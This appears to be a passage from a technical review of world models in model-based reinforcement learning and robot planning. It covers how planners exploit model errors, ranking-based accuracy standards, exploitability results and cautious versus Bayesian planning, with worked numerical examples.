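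Xu and colleagues also warn that a pessimistic model is not necessarily an accurate one. On one set of tasks, their model rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it rated 99% of successes as likely failures. Better predictions also didn't make the robots more successful in simulation, though the robots were already succeeding about 97% of the time. In *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026), adding failed grasps to the training data reduced error by 18% when predicting where an object would move in similar cases, but training on successes alone gave the best predictions of a steady hold.

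Real failures can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing people two imagined sequences and asking which is more realistic. The wording matters because someone asked which route through a maze was better might choose one that goes through a wall. After 1,600 comparisons, a model's accuracy on a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, the answers came from a program that knew the true maze, and real people would make some mistakes.

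### Judging proposals instead of optimising them

A world model can be good at comparing a few sensible plans even if long searches exploit its errors. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The existing planner calculated which small changes to its actions would lower the predicted cost, made them, and repeated this up to 90 times. The first ten rounds reduced the robot's average distance to its target from 25.3 to 23.0 in the model's units. After 90 rounds the distance was 23.4, even though the predicted distance had kept falling throughout.

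Liu and colleagues then saved the simulator's state at 300 points. At each point, they tried eight candidate plans from each of three sources. They ranked all the plans with the same world model. Random choice would pick the best of eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the candidates | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | How often the model picked the best | Actual distance from the target after the model's pick |
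|---|---|---|---|
| Long search through the model | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

The learned proposals came from a separate network trained on recorded actions and their outcomes, so it could suggest actions suited to the current target. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but choosing from them left the robot furthest from its target. Accurate ranking helped little because those actions were not selected with the target in mind, and all the options were poor.

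A judge can also tolerate some kinds of error. If it underestimates every plan's distance from the target by 10, it will still pick the right plan. The step-by-step search tolerates less error, because it follows any change in the actions that improves the predicted outcome, whether or not the actual outcome improves.

In 450 attempts at the maze, the original planner succeeded 67.6% of the time. Carrying out a single learned proposal without judging it worked 44.7% of the time, but using the world model to choose among many proposals raised this to 78.7%. Making five small corrections to each proposal before choosing, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal, raised it to 89.1%. In a separate test on one of the models, success was higher with two corrections (94.7%) than with twenty (90.7%). On a cube task, a single proposal succeeded every time, so the world model could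 not improve the result.

### Keeping proposals near the data

The cross-entropy method normally starts from random actions. For a four-legged robot, that means sending unrelated commands to eight joints, which makes the robot twitch rather than step. The world model was trained on data from walking robots, so the planner starts by using it to predict the results of movements unlike any in its training data.

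Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-JEPA*, had the planner search over codes for short sequences of actions instead of the actions themselves, using the same search method. They trained a network to compress recorded sequences into these codes and to turn the codes back into actions suited to the robot's current state. They arranged the codes so that one drawn at random from the planner's usual bell curve would normally produce a realistic movement.

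Across four tasks and three kinds of world model, success at reaching goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62%. For the four-legged robot, success at reaching goals two maze cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%. The new model was no more accurate than the old one on the recorded data, but it was usually more accurate on the planner's first candidates, which are the options the planner has to compare. The improvement disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the training that matched the codes to the planner's bell curve.

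A search that starts near the data can still move away from it. On a two-room task with goals 80 steps away, drawing one set of codes and choosing the best succeeded 94% of the time, while refining the same kind of codes over several rounds succeeded only 69% of the time. But a planner that stays near the data is less likely to find a good action that nobody has recorded.

If a robot has a fairly good controller, a planner can search near the actions the controller would take. In *Back on Track* (2026), by Crosby, Wang and colleagues, a monitor checks for signs that the controller is no longer making progress. The planner then uses the cross-entropy method to look for a short correction, starting from the controller's next actions and varying them in ways that are common in the recorded data. Over 3,000 simulated trials, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The corrections saved 369 attempts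 that would have failed, but caused 102 failures in attempts that would have succeeded. On a real robot opening a lunchbox, success rose from 40% in 120 trials to 60% in 50.

### When search does no harm

Six of Tian and colleagues' thirteen combinations lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, and two of those lost none. Their check didn't significantly improve success in any of the six, and sometimes success was lower with it, as in the simple maze, where it fell from 100% to 92%. They recommend first testing a planner on about 50 problems, carrying out its plan after every round. This is easy in a simulator, which can return to the same starting point, but much harder with a real robot.

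Many planners can also make up for a bad search by replanning, because they can observe where their last actions actually led. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the planner makes a new plan at every step, starting from what remains of the previous one. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds and then allows another plan. With two plans, the cross-entropy method succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On the cube task, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%, even with replanning.

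Replanning works only if the agent can still reach the goal after its first mistake. An agent on the wrong side of a wall, for example, can walk back to the door. In one of Crosby and colleagues' tasks, the world model predicted that some grasps of a thin wine bottle would succeed when the robot was going to miss, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. This was the only one of their ten tasks where planning made the robot less successful.

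## How accurate must a planner's predictions be?

A planner is choosing between three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 10, 6 and 1. It could use either of two world models:

| | A | B | C | Total error | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 6 | 1 | | |
| First model's prediction | 20 | 5 | 4 | 14 | A |
| Second model's prediction | 9 | 9.5 | 1 | 4.5 | B |

All of the first model's predictions are false, but a planner using it still chooses the best option. The second model's predictions are much closer to the truth overall and exactly right about C, but a planner using it chooses B and gets 6 instead of 10.

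The choice depends on how the errors differ between options. A is really 4 better than B, so the planner will choose A unless the model's errors favour B by at least 4. The second model overestimates B by 3.5 and underestimates A by 1, which together favour B by 4.5, so the planner chooses B. The first model's errors are larger, but they favour A.

Researchers have studied three standards for a world model: that its predicted values are close to the true ones, that it gives the right results in the planner's own calculations, and that it ranks the options in the right order.

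### Predicted values that are nearly right

In a long task, a planner compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). This number is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly how many steps ahead the planner takes into account.

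The simulation lemma, from work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how wrong the value of a policy can be if the model is nearly right about each step. Suppose the model gets the rewards right and, for any state and action, puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. The lemma then says that

|predicted value − true value| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The square is there because errors build up. Each step adds another chance of up to δ that the model has gone wrong, and going wrong can cost all the reward that remains. But the lemma overcounts, since after enough steps it adds up to more than a 100% chance of having gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this and get the smallest limit that always holds:

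|predicted value − true value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With δ at 1%, the two limits are:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The original limit is useless in the last row, where no value can be above 1,000. But even the better limit allows very large errors. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a machine that pays $1 a day and never breaks is worth $100. If a model predicts a 1% chance each day that the machine will break for good, its predicted value is about $50.

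If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most B, the policy the planner chooses is at most 2B worse than the best one. In the worst case, the model undervalues the best policy by B and overvalues the chosen one by B. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) makes the same point by saying that the model ranks two policies correctly whenever their true values differ by more than 2B.

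This standard is safe but very demanding. The first model in the opening example is wrong by up to 10, so the rule allows a loss of 20, but the planner actually loses nothing. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) uses a less demanding limit, based on the difference between the model's error on the best policy and its error on the chosen one. For the second model this difference is 4.5, close to the actual loss of 4, whereas the usual rule gives 7. The difference is zero if a model undervalues every policy by the same amount.

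### Right results in the planner's calculations

A planner usually values an action by adding the expected reward from the next step to the discounted value of the state it leads to. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) proposes that a model need only give the right results in calculations like this. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of ways to value states, if they give the same result for every combination of a policy and a way to value states.

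Whether a model is accurate enough for planning depends on what the planner values. Suppose a courier's route takes either 10 or 30 minutes, with equal probability, and her model predicts that it always takes 20. The model is wrong about every trip, but if each minute costs her $1, it still gives the right expected cost of $20. If she is instead paid only for arriving within 25 minutes, the model predicts that she will always be paid, when she will be paid only half the time.

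Only a perfect model gives the right result for every possible way of valuing states. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that the model assign each policy its true value. Many models can meet this standard while getting irrelevant things wrong, such as the background of an image. The paper proves that if a model assigns the true value to every deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random), any policy that is best according to the model is also best in reality.

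They also show that leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee. If that policy is the only best one, the model may undervalue it and lead the planner to choose another. The model can ignore many facts about the world, but the guarantee still depends on its predictions about policies the planner will never follow.

Grimm and colleagues argue that this helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero's training compares the values its model predicts with values based on what happened. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of training can favour the wrong model if the model is probabilistic.

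Suppose the courier's trips can last only 10, 25 or 30 minutes, and training scores a model by squaring the difference between one trip drawn from it and one real trip, with lower scores being better. A perfect model, which predicts 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, is off by 20 minutes half the time, so its average score is 200. A model that always predicts 25 minutes averages 125, so training favours it even though it overestimates the average trip by 5 minutes. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the part of the score that comes from the model's own randomness. The perfect model then scores 100, while the other still scores 125.

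Training also tests the model only on policies like those that produced the data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's model can become increasingly inaccurate as policies differ more from these, which limits how much MuZero can improve by planning.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much it matters where a model's errors are. In their simulated task, an agent on a small grid must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model predicts twelve numbers, of which six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as a wandering object.

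Researchers added noise to a model's predictions, sometimes to the numbers that mattered for the task and sometimes to irrelevant ones. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other. The planner succeeded 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model, when almost all the error was in the irrelevant numbers, but 37% of the time when most of it was in the numbers that mattered. Small errors in position did no harm because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square.

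Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the task, a colour that had been a distraction in the first determined which of two goals was safe. Errors about the colour that had been harmless now made a model bad.

Accuracy over one step can also be a poor guide to longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of a world model on a two-room task. For nearby goals, success rose with accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. For goals four times as far away, the version with the lowest one-step error performed worst.

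Errors shared by all the options cancel out when they change every option's value equally, as when a model undervalues every policy by the same amount. But many planners score actions by their predicted distance from a goal, and the same error in predicted position can affect each action's score differently. Suppose the goal is at position 5, and two actions really lead to positions 2 and 6, so the second is better. A model that adds 3 to both predicts 5 and 9, so the first action appears to reach the goal exactly and the planner chooses it.

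This may be why the results in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) are mixed. The paper separates errors shared by all the candidate actions from errors that differed between them. The shared errors were larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the errors that differed produced a better ranking than correcting only the shared errors. In a separate test that carried out the chosen actions, however, correcting the shared errors worked better on two tasks.

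### The right order

Someone choosing between finished policies may only need to know how well they perform relative to each other. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team tested eight versions of a robot's control policy, both on real robots and inside a model that generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. The predicted success rates were too low, but the model ranked the policies accurately.

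The team measured ranking mistakes by their size. For each controller, they took the largest true gap between it and any controller that the model wrongly placed above or below it, then averaged these gaps over all the controllers. The second model in the opening example scores (4 + 4 + 0)/3 ≈ 2.7. The measure counts mistakes at the bottom of the ranking as much as mistakes at the top, so a model that predicted 10, 1 and 6 would do worse, with (0 + 5 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.3, even though the planner would still choose A.

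*PrimeSim* (2026) gives an example of prediction errors among the best options. One world model ranked eight robot controllers perfectly. Another had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true order, but it underestimated the strongest controllers the most. It predicted success rates of 67%, 69.3% and 66.7% for three controllers that actually succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, so it ranked the best of the three last. Still, someone choosing among these three by predicted success rate would have picked the second best and lost only 3 percentage points.

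Ariq and Ahmad found that a good ranking can become less useful as the number of options grows. They used models to rank 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, robot running and robot walking. The models put about 98% of pairs in the right order for running and 90% for walking. Ariq and Ahmad then repeatedly drew random groups of policies and had the model pick the best in each. For walking, the average loss from the model's pick rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale when the groups grew from 8 policies to 32, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse. For running, the loss was tiny and shrank as the groups grew.

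It is also hard to confirm that a choice is right. Ariq and Ahmad checked the model's leading candidates with up to 64 trials in the true environment, using a method designed to keep the chance of ruling out the best policy small. Even with all 64 trials, they could certify a winner in only 13% of the running tests and none of the walking tests.

### Reversals are almost unavoidable

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Bhamidipaty and four colleagues ask when a model can avoid ranking any two policies the wrong way round. Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its predicted value. They call the model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

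J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

This is broader than model exploitation as the last section used the term, because a planner might choose neither of the two policies. The definition also depends on which policies are available. Bhamidipaty and colleagues set aside cases in which all the policies have the same value, either in reality or according to the model. They also set aside models equivalent to the truth, which rank every pair of policies correctly, including ties.

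The first result is that every remaining model is exploitable on the set of all non-stationary policies, which can do different things in the same state at different times. The proof uses mixtures of policies, whose value is a weighted average of the values of the policies they mix. Mixtures cause trouble even for the first model in the opening example, which ranks A, B and C correctly. Suppose the planner can also toss a fair coin to choose between A and C. The toss is really worth 5.5, slightly less than B, but the model values the toss at 12 and B at only 5, so it wrongly ranks the toss above B.

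A stationary policy always uses the same action probabilities in the same state. Mixing the probabilities of two such policies doesn't simply average their values, so the proof has to be different. If a small change to a policy's probabilities would raise its true value but lower its predicted value, then making that change and making the opposite one give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If no policy has such a change, the model must be equivalent to the truth.

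This result covers any set that contains some policy together with all slight variations on it. Examples include the set of all stationary policies, the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best, however small the distance, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A planner therefore can't avoid reversals just by ignoring bad policies. But the paper's title is a little too strong, since an imperfect model can be equivalent to the truth. A model that is wrong only about the colour of the walls would rank every policy correctly if nothing depended on the colour.

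A planner with only a few policies to compare might hope for a guarantee, and one exists for a related problem called reward hacking, in which an agent does well by a flawed measure of success and badly by the true one. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for any finite set of policies that meets some mild conditions, there is a second measure that is not equivalent to the true one but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. The two measures can disagree only about whether policies are tied.

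Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the corresponding claim about world models is false. In a version of their counterexample, a light starts red or green with equal probability, and an agent presses a left or a right button. The agent scores a point for pressing left on red or right on green. However the light changes, a policy that always presses the scoring button scores every time, one that always presses the other button never scores, and one that always presses left falls somewhere in between. Every possible model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so none can differ only over ties. A planner will still choose the best of these policies whatever its model predicts about the light.

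### What a reversal means for the choice

A planner chooses the policy its model ranks highest, so reversals further down the ranking make no difference. When the coin toss is added, the first model puts B and the toss in the wrong order, but it still correctly ranks A first. Reversals near the top can change the choice, but the loss may be small. If two policies are both within 1 point of the best, choosing the worse one instead of the other loses at most 1 point.

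A model without reversals can still lead to a bad choice. Suppose it predicts 10, 10 and 1 for the three options. It doesn't rank any pair the wrong way round, because it treats A and B as tied. But a planner that breaks ties at random will choose B half the time and lose 4 each time it does.

Ariq and Ahmad also found that reversals can do harm even when training doesn't generally find policies that look like improvements. They took ten policies for each task and trained them further inside a fixed world model. The policies' average true score fell by 22 points for running and 29 for walking, while their predicted scores fell by only 5 and 17. The main problem was that the model underestimated the damage. One policy's true score fell from 329 to 150, while its predicted score rose from 372 to 373.

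### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a weaker standard. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses two policies whose true values differ by more than ε and whose predicted values also differ by more than ε. For this to happen, the model must be wrong by more than ε about at least one of them. Lobel and Parr's limit on such errors therefore gives a safe horizon:

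H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If each step pays between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. For example:

| Share of probability the model may misplace (δ) | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 steps | 16.5 steps |
| 1% | 11 steps | 37 steps |
| 0.01% | 101 steps | 322 steps |

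To plan about ten times as far with the same tolerance for small reversals, a planner needs a model roughly a hundred times as accurate.

Any longer horizon is unsafe for some models. Suppose the machine that pays $1 a day has two buttons, and someone must press one of them each day. One is harmless, while the other has a 1% chance of breaking the machine for good. If the model has the buttons swapped, a planner with a discount factor of 0.99 will press the wrong one every day and get a discounted total of about $50 instead of $100. But most models are not wrong in such a damaging way. In two of the paper's examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, although the formula allowed for about 8.8 and 8.5.

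Ruling out large reversals does not alone ensure a good choice. The second model in the opening example puts B ahead of A by only 0.5, so it is not ε-exploitable for any ε of 0.5 or more. Yet the planner loses 4 by relying on it. Within the safe horizon, the planner can lose at most 2ε, but that bound holds because every predicted value is within ε of the truth.

### Planning for the worst

Data usually fit more than one model. A planner could therefore consider every plausible model and act only on what holds in all of them.

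If A is better than B in every plausible model, a planner should prefer A, even if it has little idea how good either is. Suppose A is worth between 60 and 100, depending on demand, and B is worth between 50 and 90. The ranges overlap, but A may still be worth 10 more than B at every level of demand.

In 2019, Alexander Peysakhovich, Christian Kroer and Adam Lerer developed a way to find such ranges for predictions about what would happen if a market's rules changed. These predictions usually assume that people act rationally. The researchers relaxed assumptions like this by a chosen amount and calculated the highest and lowest results still possible. Suppose a seller makes $100 from an auction and predicts that new rules would bring in $120 if all the bidders were perfectly rational. If allowing for small mistakes widens this prediction to between $95 and $130, she can't be sure that the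 new rules are better. But she might reasonably adopt them anyway, since she could gain up to $30 and would lose at most $5.

When no option is best in every model, a planner can choose the policy with the best worst case. If M is the set of plausible models and J(π, m) is the value of policy π when model m is true, it chooses the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over m in M of J(π, m) ]

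Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen lake or go round it. Crossing is worth 10 if the ice holds and −1,000 if it breaks, while going round is worth 5. Nine of the robot's ten models predict that the ice will hold, and one predicts that it will break. If the robot relies on a single model, it will probably cross. Under the max-min rule, it compares the worst outcomes, −1,000 and 5, and goes round, which saves it if the tenth model is right.

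### Penalties for uncertainty

Finding the worst of all plausible models is often impractical. In 2020, researchers found simpler ways to be cautious when a program must learn from a fixed set of data and can't try anything for itself. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each action:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error there, and λ converts that error into lost value. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's actual error, any policy is worth at least as much in reality as in the penalised model. In the opening example, suppose the planner has upper limits of 1, 4 and 1 on the second model's errors about A, B and C. Subtracting these limits from the predictions of 9, 9.5 and 1 leaves 8, 5.5 and 0, so the planner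 correctly chooses A.

In practice nobody knows the right limit. Yu and colleagues estimate it from the variance their learned models predict, so their proof doesn't strictly apply. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at about the same time, stops an imagined sequence of actions when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues think a gradual penalty may be better, because it lets the program take a few uncertain steps to reach a familiar situation.

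*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives a theoretical argument for this kind of caution. It proves that, for a class of simple environments, a pessimistic method has essentially the best possible worst-case performance. But a method with the best worst case can still do poorly in most of the situations it encounters. Bhamidipaty and colleagues proposed using people's judgements to repair the model instead, partly because they think avoiding uncertain actions limits how well a program can generalise beyond its data.

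### What caution costs

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses two slot machines to show a drawback of penalising uncertainty. The data come entirely from the first machine, which pays out half the time. A program that penalises uncertainty heavily enough will never try the second machine.

Suppose the program has 100 plays, each payout is worth 1, and the second machine pays out either 10% or 90% of the time. If the program always plays the first machine, its expected total is 50. If it instead tries the second machine ten times and then keeps playing whichever looks better, it can expect about 90 if the second machine is good and about 1 + 45 = 46 if it is bad. The average is 68 if both cases are equally likely. The max-min rule still chooses the first machine because 50 is more than 46, so the program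 gives up 18 on average to avoid a possible loss of 4.

Ni and colleagues prefer a Bayesian planner, which averages over the plausible models, weighting each by its probability, much as Lewis's formula averages over dependency hypotheses. They built one and tested it on 33 standard datasets. Overall, it did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven datasets. It did best when the data came from poor policies, which is when a program has the most to gain by doing something new.

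The program works best when it simulates long sequences, often of 64 to 512 steps, despite the advice to keep horizons short when a model is inaccurate. A program that simulates only a few steps has to rely on a learned estimate of everything that comes afterwards, and such estimates tend to be too high for untried actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, this estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps and only 13% after 200. The program still limits model error by stopping a sequence when its models disagree too much.

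### Can the planner trust its probabilities?

A Bayesian planner would send the robot across the ice only if the chance that the ice will break is below about 1 in 200. If all ten models are equally likely, crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 on average, so the robot should go round. The max-min rule would send it round even if the chance were one in a billion. But if the planner added a far-fetched model in which going round also ends in disaster, the rule would no longer favour going round. Bayesians object that the rule's choice depends only on which models count as plausible, not on how plausible they are.

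The best reply is that the planner may not have a probability it can trust. Suppose the robot's designers think the chance that the ice will break is between 0.1% and 0.8%, but have no good reason to choose a figure within that range. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that it can be reasonable to treat this kind of uncertainty differently from a known risk. Many people do, and their preference for known risks is called ambiguity aversion. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized it with a rule that ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over a range of probabilities. This rule is less extreme than looking only at the worst outcome. If the range were 0.1% to 0.3%, crossing would have an expected utility of at least 7, and the robot should cross.

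When the range is 0.1% to 0.8%, the two approaches lead to different choices. A Bayesian who considers the two ends equally likely uses the average, 0.45%, which makes crossing worth about 5.5, so the robot should cross. An ambiguity-averse planner uses 0.8%, which makes crossing worth 1.9, so the robot should go round.

If the true chance is 0.8%, crossing is about 3.1 worse on average than going round, and if it is 0.1%, going round is about 4 worse than crossing. These figures include the loss of the robot, so someone who wants to minimise the largest possible shortfall should send it across. Someone who thinks this is reckless may believe that losing the robot is worse than −1,000, and a Bayesian can account for that by changing the number.
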